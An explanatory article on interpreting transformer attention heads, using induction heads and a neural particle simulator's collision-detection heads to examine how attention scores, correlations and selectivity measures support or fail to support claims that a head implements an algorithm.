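# Identifying Attention Heads That Implement an Algorithm from Their Attention Patterns

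## Attention heads and the particle simulator used as the main example

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a list of vectors, with one vector per word in a language model, per image patch in a vision model, or per particle in some models of physics. Most of its parts process each vector separately, while attention heads move information between positions in the list. For every position it updates, a head assigns each source position an attention weight between 0 and 1. The table of these weights for one input is the head's attention pattern. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight.

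Attention patterns are easy to plot, and some follow a simple rule. Many language models contain a head that puts almost all its weight on the previous word. A model trained to simulate colliding particles contains heads that put almost all their weight on whichever particles are touching. Researchers therefore name heads after what they attend to, and the name tends to imply a stronger claim, that the head carries out that step of an algorithm. Whether a pattern can support this claim depends on the few matrix products used to compute it.

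### What a head computes

Write x_j for the vector at position j. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn each vector into a query, q_j = W_Q x_j, a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every source position, and then applies the softmax function, which makes the results positive and makes them sum to 1:

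α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

The number α_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to source j. (Most implementations first divide the dot products by a constant, which only changes their scale.) If a position has three sources and the dot products are 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.4, 1 and 1, and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Dot products of 12, 10 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the differences between them matter.

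The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by its fourth matrix:

h_i = W_O Σ_j α_ij v_j

The layer adds h_i to the vector at position i. A layer usually has several heads, and each adds its own contribution independently.

The two formulas have no parameters in common, a point Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. W_Q and W_K determine the attention pattern, while W_V and W_O determine what information the head moves, so one can study either pair alone. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In the simplified, attention-only models they study, the rest of the second run is linear.

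So a pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes. Two heads in a physics model could have identical patterns while one copies the attended particle's velocity and the other copies its position. A third could have the same pattern but a W_O full of zeros, so it would have no effect.

That last case is fairly plausible, because Elhage and colleagues observed that language-model heads often have a resting position, a default token that receives the weight when no other token matches. The value vector at that token is small, so even a large weight on it has almost no effect on the head's output. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting. This helps with resting positions because it shows how large a vector arrives from each source, but it doesn't show what the vector contains.

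In the first layer, x_j describes only position j. By the second layer, earlier heads have added information from other positions to it. A head in a later layer that attends to the word "sat" may therefore do so because of information an earlier head stored at that position, rather than the word itself.

### Induction heads

The best-known named head, the induction head, works this way. It continues repeated sequences. If the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head makes [B] more likely to come next, whatever A and B are. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, because B followed A last time and so probably will again. Elhage and colleagues found and named the induction head in small two-layer language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then gave it a working definition and looked for it in 34 models with up to 13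 billion parameters.

It takes two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which we can treat as one token per word. The model has reached the second "cat" and has to predict the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The vector at "sat" now holds the word "sat" plus a record that "cat" came before.
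2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from that record and its query from the current token. The query at the second "cat" matches the key at "sat", because "sat" is the one position with "cat" before it. Most of the attention weight goes there.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices carry the identity of the attended token forward and raise the model's score for "sat".

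Once "sat" is in place, the same steps pick out "on", then "the", and so on through the sentence.

A single-layer model cannot do this because its heads receive only the raw token at each source position, and the raw token "sat" doesn't indicate that "cat" preceded it. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in using earlier text that normally requires two layers.

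The prefix-matching score helps find induction heads in a large model by measuring how much each head attends where an induction head should. Each test sequence is a start marker followed by a block of 25 random tokens repeated four times, with very common and very rare tokens left out. The score is the head's average attention to the expected positions over ten such sequences. Tom Lieberum, who replicated the search on public models in a comment printed with the paper, wrote that at the last [A], the head attends to the earlier [B]. With 25-token blocks, [B] is 24 places back from a token in the second copy, and 24 or 49 places back from a token in the third.

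The tokens need to be random so that repetition is the only pattern a head can use. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to "sat" because cats often sit, and it would look like an induction head without being one.

Prefix matching concerns only queries and keys, so Olsson and colleagues paired it with a copying score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the head's output favours the token it attends to. A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In their 40-layer model, a head that repeats text word for word scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, while a head that lines up words with their translations scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. In their models above 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so their output favoured tokens other than the attended one. Someone looking only at attention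 patterns would classify all of these as induction heads.

The attention pattern also doesn't show how the head produces it. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an older language model. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position one after it. The plot would look the same. If "implements an algorithm" means carrying out a particular sequence of steps, a regular pattern is compatible with at least two such sequences.

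### The simulator

Such labels are hard to test on language because it is often unclear what a head should be attending to. Physics is easier because anyone can compute from two particles' positions whether they are touching. *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, is therefore a convenient main example. It describes a small transformer that predicts how a set of particles will move, and identifies some of its heads as collision detection heads.

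The physical system is a two-dimensional box of 64 falling discs, each with diameter 1 and mass 1 (these set the units for everything else). The box is 28 wide and 14 high. The discs start at random positions with random velocities, fall under gravity of 9.8, bounce off one another and the walls, and settle. A conventional simulator computes the motion in steps of 0.005 time units, and after 1,024 steps the discs have generally stopped moving.

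Each training example is a pair of successive states, and the model learns to predict the positions and velocities in the second from those in the first, one time step earlier. Training lasts 64,000 training steps with 64 examples each, or about 4.1 million examples, equivalent to 4,000 complete simulations. The model never sees the same example twice, so it cannot rely on memorising states.

Inside the network, a two-layer embedding turns the four numbers that describe a particle (two for position, two for velocity) into a vector of 128 numbers. Four transformer layers follow, with eight heads each. Every particle can attend to the 63 others but not to itself, so one head's pattern for one state contains 64 × 63 = 4,032 weights. After the last layer, a linear map turns each particle's vector into an acceleration a_i, and fixed equations do the rest:

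v_i′ = v_i + Δt (a_i + g)

p_i′ = p_i + Δt v_i′

Here p_i and v_i are the position and velocity of particle i, the primes mark their values one step later, Δt is 0.005 and g is gravity. (This v is not the value vector in the attention formula.) Gravity and the rule that moving things keep moving come from outside the network, so the network only has to supply the acceleration from collisions. That acceleration should be zero for a particle in free fall with nothing near it.

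Two design choices affect how to read the attention patterns, and the first concerns the walls. Hitchcock and colleagues represent walls as rows of fixed virtual particles that take no part in attention. Before the first layer, the network sums the learned embeddings of all the wall particles within distance 2 of each disc and adds the sum to that disc's vector. A disc pressed against the floor therefore already has information about the floor in its vector, and no attention pattern shows that contact. For these heads, "collision detection" can only mean detecting collisions between discs.

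The other choice lets a head attend to nothing. In ordinary attention the weights must sum to 1, so a particle alone in mid-air would still have to spread its attention over 63 irrelevant particles. The simulator uses an option in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, that adds a zero vector to the keys and another to the values. A zero key has a dot product of 0 with any query, and exp(0) is 1, so the formula becomes

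α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / (1 + Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l))

and whatever weight goes to the extra entry multiplies a zero value and vanishes.

As a made-up example, suppose a particle's dot product with each of the 63 others is −10. Standard softmax would give each of them a weight of 1/63, so the particle would receive the average of 63 unrelated values. With the zero vector, the 63 weights add up to only about 0.003, and the head contributes almost nothing. If one of the others then touches the particle and its dot product rises to 5, its weight rises to 0.993. The absolute size of the dot products now matters, not only the differences between them, so a head can contribute almost nothing when no other particle is relevant. The resting positions of language-model heads serve a similar purpose, but they leave large, misleading weights on the plot, whereas an inactive head in the simulator leaves it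 blank.

Hitchcock and colleagues trained this network five times, each time from new random weights. The network has 4 layers of 8 heads, so there are 32 heads per training run and 160 in all. They count layers from zero, so the head they call 2-7 is in the third layer.

To check that the trained networks had learned the physics, they fed each one its own predictions for 1,000 steps. The motion looked right, and the total energy, averaged over different starting states, fell much as it did in the conventional simulator. This check is fairly coarse, because average energy can be right even when individual discs follow the wrong paths. Still, a network that couldn't handle collisions would be unlikely to pass it, so the trained networks should contain a mechanism for handling them.

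### What counts as a collision

Real discs would bounce apart on contact. Simulated ones overlap slightly, and the overlap produces the force. Two discs of diameter 1 are in collision when their centres are less than 1 apart, and the overlap is δ = 1 − d_ij, where d_ij is the distance between the centres. Hitchcock and colleagues use a damped linear spring, which in its usual form pushes the discs apart along the line between their centres with force

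F = k δ + γ u

where u is the speed at which the overlap is growing, the spring constant k is 1000 and the damping coefficient γ is 10.

At an overlap of 0.01, one hundredth of a diameter, the spring force is 1000 × 0.01 = 10. With mass 1, the acceleration is also 10, so over one step of 0.005 the disc's velocity changes by 0.05, before damping. Gravity changes it by 0.049 in the same step, so a disc balanced on top of another sinks into it by just under 0.01 and stays there. Settled discs are therefore always colliding by this definition, and "collision" covers both a bounce and a pile at rest.

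If the discs are closing at a speed of 1, which is typical of their random starting velocities, the damping term adds another 10 to the force, doubling it. For two discs that meet head-on, the equation gives a contact time of about 0.07 time units, or 14 steps, and the discs separate at roughly half the speed at which they met. A bounce therefore spans many training examples, and in each of them the network can detect the overlap from the current positions alone.

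Computing the force also requires the direction and distance from one disc to the other, for the spring term, and their relative velocity, for the damping term. A head that helps with this must use its queries and keys to pick out the touching disc and its values to bring back that disc's position and velocity. Hitchcock and colleagues classified heads by where they attend, using a score for the share of attention that lands close to the particle being updated. They did not run an ablation, which means removing a head's output and seeing what the model then gets wrong. Their plots show that some heads attend to the right discs, but not what information those heads bring back.

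## Measuring how much a head attends to colliding particles

Hitchcock and colleagues classify each head in the disc simulator by one number, its collision detection score. They define the score in words, as the expected attention a head assigns "within a small, fixed radius of each query particle". The query particle is the one the head is updating. Scores range from 0, for a head that never attends to nearby particles, to 1, for a head that attends only to them.

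### Two readings of the score

Taken literally, the definition corresponds to this formula:

S = E[ (1/N) Σ_i Σ_(j near i) α_ij ]

Here N is the number of particles, "j near i" means that the centre of j lies within a distance r of the centre of i, and E is an average over states of the system. The measure is the sum of each disc's attention weights on all the discs within r, averaged over the 64 discs and over many states.

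Because the simulator's zero vector can absorb weight, the attention a particle assigns need not add up to 1. So one can also ask what share of the assigned attention lands nearby:

S_share = E[ Σ_i Σ_(j near i) α_ij ] / E[ Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) α_ij ]

Suppose there are only four particles. A and B touch, and each gives the other a weight of 0.9. C is alone and attends to nothing. D is also alone but gives a weight of 0.1 to A, which is far away. The nearby weights add up to 1.8. Dividing by the four particles gives a score of 0.45. Dividing by the 1.9 of attention that the particles assign in total gives about 0.95. (Working out each particle's own share first and then averaging would give 0.67, after leaving out C, whose share is 0/0.)

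The head in this example identifies collisions almost perfectly. It attends from each particle in the only collision to the other, and barely attends to anything else. It scores 0.45 on the first formula because half the particles have nothing to collide with, so that formula depends on how crowded the box is as well as on the head.

The paper's wording fits both formulas, though "expected attention" suggests the first. But if a head always puts a weight of 0.5 on nearby particles and leaves the other 0.5 to the zero vector, only the second formula gives it a score of 1. According to the paper, this head should score 1 because all the attention it assigns to particles goes to nearby ones.

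The formulas also treat missed collisions differently. If a head assigns no attention in half of all collisions, its average roughly halves while its share stays the same. The second formula could therefore give a head that responds only in some situations the same score as one that responds in all of them.

Neither formula depends on how a head divides its attention among the neighbours a disc is touching. If a disc touches three others, a head scores the same whether it puts 0.3 of its attention on each or 0.9 on one of them, although the disc's acceleration depends on all three.

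The paper doesn't state the radius either. The only radius among its settings is the distance of 2 used for wall particles. Discs touch at a distance of 1, so a smaller radius would miss some contacts and a larger one would include some discs that aren't touching. At a radius of 2, two discs could count as "nearby" with a gap one disc wide between them.

The radius matters for the first formula because a disc with no neighbours within distance r adds 0 to it, however good the head is. A rough calculation shows how often this happens. At the start of a simulation, 64 discs are scattered over an area of 28 × 14 = 392. If their positions were independent and the walls didn't matter, a disc would have on average 63 × πr² / 392 neighbours. For r = 1.5, that is 1.1 neighbours and about a 32% chance of having none. For r = 2, it is 2.0 neighbours and about a 13% chance of having none.

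A disc dropped from the top of the box takes about 340 of the 1,024 steps to reach the floor, so scattered states might make up a third of the data. Even if every disc had a neighbour after that, the first formula could give a score of at most about 0.89 for r = 1.5, or 0.96 for r = 2. The heads that Hitchcock and colleagues call true collision detection heads score about 0.95. They could have reached that score under the first formula with a large radius, or under the second with almost any radius.

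### What a head with no preference would score

A score of 0.95 needs to be compared with the score of a head whose attention doesn't depend on collisions. The simplest such head attends equally to all 63 other discs. A disc can touch at most six others of the same size, so this head would score at most 6/63, or about 0.10.

This baseline changes with the radius and the state. In a perfectly packed pile, 18 discs lie within a radius of 2, which raises the baseline to 0.29. Among scattered discs, with r = 1.5, it is 1.1/63, or about 0.02. Piles in this simulator fall between these values, because 64 discs in a box 28 wide form a pile only two or three layers deep, and discs at the edge of a pile have fewer neighbours.

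The contrast is larger when measured per disc. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on six nearby discs and spreads 0.05 over the other 57, the average nearby disc gets a weight of 0.158, about 180 times the 0.0009 that the average distant disc gets. This ratio, attention to a chosen target divided by attention to a baseline of other positions, is the head's selectivity. A head that weights all discs equally has a selectivity of 1 whatever the radius, so selectivity is easier to compare between papers than a raw score.

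Low scores are harder to interpret because heads in this simulator can be inactive. For an inactive head that spreads its tiny weights evenly, the first formula gives a score close to 0, but the second still gives 0.10 in the packed pile. Hitchcock and colleagues show one head without collision behaviour that scores 0.02. Under the first formula, that score could mean the head is inactive, but under the second it would probably mean the head attends to nearby discs less than it would if it spread its weights evenly.

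### Correlation between attention and distance

A second measure, the attention-distance correlation, needs no radius:

c = 1/(N² − N) × Σ_(i≠j) corr(d_ij, α_ij)

For an ordered pair of discs i and j, corr(d_ij, α_ij) is the correlation, across many different states, between the distance d_ij separating them and the weight α_ij that i gives to j. It is −1 if the weight falls linearly as the distance grows, 1 if it rises linearly, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Averaging this correlation over all ordered pairs gives c. Since all the discs start at random and go through the same network, every pair should have about the same correlation, so the averaging mainly reduces noise.

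Hitchcock and colleagues took the idea of a correlation function from statistical physics, where it usually relates the same quantity at two places in a physical system. Their version relates a quantity in the network to a quantity in the system the network simulates.

The score depends only on how much attention falls inside the radius, while c depends on how attention varies over the whole range of distances. Two made-up heads show how much these measures can differ. The first gives each disc a weight that falls linearly from 0.02 at distance zero to 0 at the far corner of the box. Its c is −1, the strongest possible value, but six touching neighbours get only about 0.12 between them, barely more than they would get from a head with no preference.

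The second head is a perfect contact detector: disc i gives disc j a fixed weight when they touch and 0 otherwise. Suppose they touch in 4% of states, their average distance is 1 when they touch and 10 when they don't, and the standard deviation of the distance is 6. Then

corr = (1 − 10) × √(0.04 × 0.96) / 6 ≈ −0.29

The contact detector has the weaker correlation because a straight line fits a sudden drop poorly. The correlation can also be weak in real heads. In one head that becomes a true collision detection head, the absolute value of c is only about 0.19 at the end of training, based on the curve Hitchcock and colleagues fitted. They therefore classify heads by the score and use c to follow them over training, where it tends to change as a power law.

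Multiplying all of a head's weights by a constant leaves c unchanged, so a nearly inactive head can have the same c as a very active one. The paper plots the absolute value of c, which hides whether a head prefers near or distant discs.

Because the correlation c is computed across states, it also reflects differences between them. The discs are closer together on average once they have fallen into a shallow pile. A head that attended equally to every disc in settled states and to none in free fall would therefore have a slightly negative c, even if it didn't respond to individual distances.

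### Nearness and contact

Both measures depend on distance, but the label "collision detection" refers to contact. Two discs with centres 0.99 apart are in contact and repel each other, while at 1.01 they don't touch and the force is zero. With any radius above 1.01, attention to a disc at either distance counts the same.

In a settled pile, a disc's nearest neighbour is almost always touching it, so a head that always attended to the nearest disc would almost always attend to a touching one. In free fall, the nearest disc is usually not touching. The discs' starting velocities give them a typical relative speed of about 1.8. A disc of diameter 1 hits any disc whose centre lies in a strip 2 wide along its path, so at a density of 64/392 it has about 0.6 collisions per time unit. A collision lasts about 0.07 time units, so only about 4% of the discs are touching another at any moment. The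 average disc has about 0.6 others whose centres are between 1 and 1.5 away, so near misses outnumber contacts by roughly fifteen to one.

If scattered states make up a third of the data, a head that attended only to touching discs could not score much above 0.7 on the first formula, because it would average almost nothing in that third. A head that scored 0.95 would have to attend to many discs that aren't touching. On the second formula, a head that attended only to touching discs could score 0.95. What the label can mean therefore depends on the missing formula. All these figures are rough and assume that the score averages over whole simulations.

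Hitchcock and colleagues describe the heads as attending mostly to particles "at or near the point of collision", but a network could simulate the physics correctly with heads that only detect nearness. Such a head could retrieve the neighbour's position and velocity. Later parts of the network, which process each disc's vector separately, could then detect the collision by checking whether the discs overlap, and leave the acceleration at zero if they don't. Conventional collision code often divides the work this way, first searching quickly for candidates, as the head would, and then testing each one exactly.

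The exact test would be hard to do with attention alone. With one relevant neighbour, the attention weight on it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the dot product rises from −2.2 to 2.2. To separate contacts from near misses, a head's dot product would have to rise by that much as the distance between particles falls from 1.01 to 0.99, in a box 28 wide.

A score based on distance also leaves out velocity. With damping, the force between two discs that overlap by 0.02 is 30 if they are approaching at a speed of 1 and 10 if they are separating at that speed, but the score does not distinguish the two cases.

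Hitchcock and colleagues came closer to answering the question when they moved one disc while keeping the others in place, and drew lines from it to the discs it attended to, with more opaque lines for larger weights. They say such drawings clearly show when a head is detecting collisions and agree with the scores. But nobody could tell an overlap of 0.01 from a gap of 0.01 on such a drawing. Plotting the weight against the distance as the disc moves, from say 0.9 to 1.1, would answer the question. The weight would change sharply at 1 for a contact detector and gradually for a nearness detector.

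### Comparing objects at the same distance

Objects of different shapes and sizes allow a more direct test, because two pairs can have the same distance between their centres while only one pair is touching. Equal discs can't provide this comparison, since the distance between their centres determines whether they touch. *RigidFormer* (2026), from a team at MIT and Meta, makes the comparison and introduces a transformer that simulates three-dimensional rigid bodies. The model represents each object by one vector and passes information between these vectors through four layers with six attention heads each.

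The team used three collections of simulated scenes. MOVi-A contains cubes, cylinders and spheres, MOVi-B contains eleven shapes including gears and teapots, and MOVi-Sphere contains only spheres. They ran the model on 120 test scenes from each collection and recorded the attention between every two objects, averaged over heads and both directions, at frames up to 100. They counted two objects as in contact if their surfaces were less than 1 cm apart, and as never close if they stayed more than 10 cm apart from five frames before the recorded frame to five frames after it, so near misses fall into neither group.

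Each ratio below is the attention between objects in contact divided by the attention between objects that are never close, over all four layers. These ratios are a form of selectivity.

| Scenes | All distances | Equal distance between centroids |
|---|---|---|
| MOVi-B | 1.96 | 1.59 |
| MOVi-Sphere | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| MOVi-A | 1.28 | 1.22 |

Objects in contact received more attention in every layer and in all three collections. On MOVi-B, matching the distances reduced the excess from 0.96 to 0.59, so distance accounts for about two fifths of the preference for touching objects. The centroids are a sensible control because the model's position encoding gives the heads exactly these centroids. If the heads responded only to these positions, the ratio at equal distance should be close to 1.

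Comparing pairs at equal distance doesn't control for object size. Large objects touch at distances where small ones don't, so the touching pairs probably contain larger objects. Whether two spheres at a given distance touch depends almost entirely on their sizes. (MOVi-Sphere has two materials and four different masses, which implies two sizes.) A model that attended more to large objects could therefore produce a ratio above 1 on MOVi-Sphere. The result on MOVi-B is better evidence because whether two gears at a given distance touch also depends on how they are rotated, though sizes vary there too.

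Averaging over heads is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to label individual heads. Suppose five of the six heads in a layer had no preference, and the sixth, something like a contact head, gave touching objects 6.8 times as much attention as distant ones. If all six gave distant objects the same attention, the layer's ratio would be about 1.96. The ratio would be the same if every head mildly preferred touching objects, by a factor of 1.96, but then the layer would have nothing like a contact head.

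It is also unclear how much the model needs attention to detect collisions. For every point on an object's surface, the input already includes the displacement to the nearest point on another object or the ground, so an object's vector can indicate that something is touching it before any attention takes place. The model may still need attention to identify the other object and determine how it is moving. In the disc simulator, by contrast, a disc's vector initially contains no information about the other discs, so the network has to compare positions through attention.

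On MOVi-B, the average attention weight rises from 0.071 for objects more than 20 cm apart to 0.140 for objects less than 5 mm apart. A typical scene has six or seven objects, and the model adds 16 learned vectors, called register tokens, that objects can also attend to, so equal attention would give each object or token a weight of about 0.04. If the reported figures are raw weights, objects more than 20 cm apart still get more than an equal share, and those less than 5 mm apart get about three times an equal share.

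*RigidFormer* notes that these are correlations, and that the ratio is lower, between 1.12 and 1.24, over all 476 steps of the simulation. It doesn't explain the drop. One possible reason is that the comparison uses states predicted by the model, which drift from the true ones. In the one scene plotted, two objects touch for six frames in the true simulation, but in the predicted one they stay in contact afterwards and overlap. Later "contacts" may include many such errors. A ratio that is close to 2 early on but only about 1.2 overall is weak evidence that attention detects contact.

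### Heads identified from pictures

Some researchers have assigned roles to heads on much less evidence than this. Slack, Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Video Prediction of Dynamic Physical Simulations with Pixel-Space Spatiotemporal Transformers*, trained a model to predict the next frames of a video. Each vector represents a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. Spatial heads relate patches within a frame, and temporal heads relate the same patch across frames. In videos of balls bouncing inside a box, they picked out one spatial head as "correlating to object collisions". Its activation map brightens when the larger ball hits a wall at frame 10 and when the two balls approach and collide around frames 20 and 30, then fades afterwards.

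The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this head and doesn't report how often it is active without a collision. These figures matter because, with so many heads to choose from, some could match the collisions by chance. The smaller version of the model has 8 main layers with 12 spatial heads each, or 96 in total. If each head were active in half of all frames at random, about 12 would be active in all three of these frames. This head is also active as the particles approach each other, so it may instead respond to nearness, or to two moving objects in neighbouring patches.

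For every spatial head, Slack and colleagues report the median distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, scaled so that 0 is the patch itself and 1 is the farthest patch. However, they report it for other sets of videos. This measure would also have the same limitation as the attention-distance correlation, since a head can attend to neighbouring patches without detecting collisions.

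Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, make a similar observation about a moving hand. They trained their model on 868 hours of video recorded from young children's point of view. The model receives one complete frame and a few patches from a second frame, up to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. In scenes where a hand interacts with one or two objects, they found several heads that consistently follow the hand, which they call the causal agent, while the model predicts the object's motion.

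The hand causes the object to move, but that doesn't show that attention to the hand causes the model to predict the movement. The test suggests a simpler explanation for the attention. The model receives patches from the second frame that show the hand's new location, along with some border patches that indicate a still camera. In a separate test on other videos, Aw and colleagues found that revealing 10% of the second frame removes 90% of the prediction error. Attending to revealed patches that show movement is therefore likely to improve the model's predictions, whatever is moving. A head that attended to any revealed movement would attend to the hand in every one of these scenes. To rule this out, Aw and colleagues could reveal the new position of something that moves without touching the object, such as a second hand, and check whether the same heads ignore it.

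## Separating true, partial and unrelated heads

Hitchcock and colleagues scored all 160 heads in their five trained simulators. At the end of training, the scores form a dense cluster near 0.95 and another near 0, with several smaller clusters between about 0.3 and 0.8. They call the heads near 0.95 true collision detection heads and those in the smaller clusters partial collision detection heads. The heads near 0 show no collision detection behaviour. Separate plots for the five training runs have the same overall shape.

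The heads that score near 0 are unrelated to collisions, but they may still do something else. A head that always attended to the fastest disc in the box would also score near 0, because the score measures only collision-related behaviour.

### Three heads from one layer

The paper illustrates the three types with heads from one training run. Head 2-7 is a true head and scores 0.95, head 2-5 is partial and scores 0.78, and head 2-6 is unrelated and scores 0.02. All three are in the same layer and read the same vectors, so any difference in where they attend must come from their own query and key matrices.

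For each head, Hitchcock and colleagues drew lines showing the attention between all the discs in one free-fall state and one nearly settled state. The drawings show that head 2-7 mainly detects collisions in both states. Head 2-5 seems to detect them only in the nearly settled state, and head 2-6 doesn't seem to detect them in either.

Two drawings are weak evidence that head 2-5 works only when the discs have settled, but its score allows a rough check. If we ignore collisions on the way down, a disc that starts at a random height takes on average about 225 of the 1,024 steps to reach the floor, so discs are in free fall for about 22% of the data. Under the formula that averages each disc's nearby attention, a head that scored 0.95 for landed discs and 0 for falling ones would score about 0.74 overall, close to head 2-5's actual 0.78.

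The other formula uses the share of attention that goes to nearby discs. Such a head would still score about 0.95 under this formula if it were inactive in free fall, so a score of 0.78 would mean that head 2-5 often attends to distant discs.

It is also unclear how a head could detect that the discs have settled. The dot product that determines the weight from disc i to disc j depends only on the vectors of those two discs, so the head must use something in those vectors. Settled discs are both slow and low in the box, so a head that responded only to slow colliding discs could look the same in these drawings as one that responded only to low ones. In another training run, Hitchcock and colleagues found a head that for a while detected collisions only below a certain height, before it became a true detector. One could test which condition applies to head 2-5 by setting every velocity in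 a free-fall state to zero without changing the positions. If lines then appeared between colliding discs high in the box, speed would be the condition.

Their drawings of a single moved disc are a related test. Two ordinary states differ in the positions and velocities of all 64 discs, so a difference in attention between them could have many causes. If only one disc moves, and a line appears when it arrives beside another disc and vanishes when it leaves, the move must have caused the change.

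The paper shows these drawings for all three example heads, but without counts or scores. (One caption calls the unrelated head 2-5, apparently by mistake for 2-6.) The test changes the disc's position but not its velocity, so it can't show whether head 2-5 needs slow discs. It also shows only the attention that the moved disc gives to the other discs. The attention they give to it can differ, so it would have to be drawn separately.

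Even in head 2-7, a true head, a small group of discs near the top of the system attends in a way unrelated to collisions. Hitchcock and colleagues report that every true head has some anomaly like this, often near the top, and that they have no good explanation. A head with such an anomaly can still score about 0.95. For example, it would score 61/64 if three of the 64 discs attended entirely to distant discs and the other 61 entirely to nearby ones.

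A shortage of training examples could explain the anomalies. Discs are high in the box only early in a simulation, when few of them are touching another disc, so odd attention there would add little to the model's average error. But in a settled state, the top of the system is the top of the pile, where contacts are common, so a shortage of examples wouldn't explain anomalies there. Scoring each head by height, separately for falling and settled states, would help test this explanation.

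### What a middling score can mean

Hitchcock and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of the heads in the middle clusters and concluded that these heads detect collisions only under certain circumstances. They needed the patterns because other kinds of head can get the same score. A weak detector, for example, responds to every collision but puts only part of its attention on each one. A mixed-role head detects collisions some of the time and does something unrelated the rest of the time.

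Suppose we score three made-up heads on states in which every disc has a neighbour within the radius. Half the states are settled and half are falling. The first head detects collisions only in settled states. The second puts half its attention on nearby discs in every state and nearly all the rest on the zero vector. The third behaves like the first in settled states, but in falling states it puts nearly all its attention on the highest disc in the box.

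| Head | Nearby discs, settled | Nearby discs, falling | Overall score | Distant discs, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional detector | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Weak detector | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Mixed-role head | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Scoring the two kinds of state separately identifies the weak detector, because its score is the same for both. The other two heads still have identical scores to each other. The last column records where the rest of their attention goes, which we need to tell them apart.

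The overall scores use the first formula. Under the share formula, if each head also puts 0.02 of its attention on distant discs in settled states, the conditional and weak detectors both score 0.96, and only the mixed-role head still has an intermediate score, 0.52. So if Hitchcock and colleagues used the share formula, their partial heads must send a good deal of attention to discs that aren't nearby. That attention might be noise or a second role.

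The example works because we split the states by the right condition. Suppose the third head detected collisions for discs in the left half of the box and attended to the highest disc for those in the right half. It would score about 0.5 in both settled and falling states, just like the weak detector. One safeguard is to plot each disc's nearby attention separately before choosing any conditions. The values would cluster around 0.5 for the weak detector but near 0 and 1 for the other two heads, so the researcher would know to look for a condition.

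*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) identifies heads in GPT-2 small whose attention depends on whether the current word has already appeared in the text. It compares them to Bloom filters, data structures for checking whether an item belongs to a set. The paper scores attention separately for repeated words, a baseline and synonyms, and finds an extreme difference between the first two. A single average across all three would have depended on how many examples of each kind the test contained.

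The same paper finds no overlap among its 3 Bloom filter heads, 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads. The other 114 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads belong to none of these categories. The lack of overlap means only that no head passed more than one of the three tests, and any of the 30 could have a second role that nobody tested for.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) measures attention separately for each of eight sequence patterns. For each pattern, it records how much each head attends to each of the seven visible symbols, averaged over 25 sequences, which gives 56 numbers per head. The researchers then clustered the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, that best matched recordings of human brain activity. Nine of them attend more to a symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, seven attend more to repeated symbols, and four have no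 distinctive profile.

Only five of the eight patterns contain a symbol that occurs once. If we scored heads by their attention to that symbol and averaged over all eight patterns, a perfect novelty head would score at most 5/8, or about 0.63. It would look like a partial detector even though it attends to the symbol in every pattern that has one.

Another option is to define what an intermediate score means. *DeAR* (2026) studies heads in models that connect images and text. It describes the heads with short phrases and sorts the phrases into 12 groups, such as location, animal and emotion. It then measures how specialised each head is, using a "concept entropy", and classifies heads with intermediate values as mixed.

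But a head can have an intermediate entropy without having two roles. If this is the usual entropy of the phrases' distribution over the groups, a head with its phrases split evenly between two groups has an entropy of 1 bit. A head with 87% of its phrases in one group and the other 13% spread evenly over the remaining eleven has almost exactly the same entropy, but we would probably call it a specialist with some noise.

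### A head with several roles

Mixed-role heads exist in large models. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a clear example in *HeadVis*, which they found using a tool they built at Anthropic for browsing attention heads. The head is in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Earlier work had described it as a line-width head. It attends from one newline to the previous one and computes the length of the line between them, with help from character-counting heads in the previous layer.

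When Luger and colleagues looked at this head on a broad range of text, they saw two other behaviours. The model reads text in pieces called tokens, and years from 1000 to 1999 take up two of them. The year 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It does the same in long words that take up several tokens, such as "interpretability", where it attends from "ability" to "interpret". These two behaviours and the newlines account for most of the examples they saw.

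A researcher would have good evidence for calling this head a line-width head after testing it only on text with line breaks, or a year head after testing it only on dates. On mixed text, its score for either role would be moderate and would depend on how many dates or newlines the text contained.

The head may handle all three kinds of token pair with a single rule, such as attending to the start of whatever unit the current token ends, since tokens that look different to us can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues took the queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs for which the head's output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the years, words and newlines formed separate clusters. The researchers had labelled the pairs by simple rules about the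 tokens, without using the analysis, so the agreement between labels and clusters is evidence that the head has three roles.

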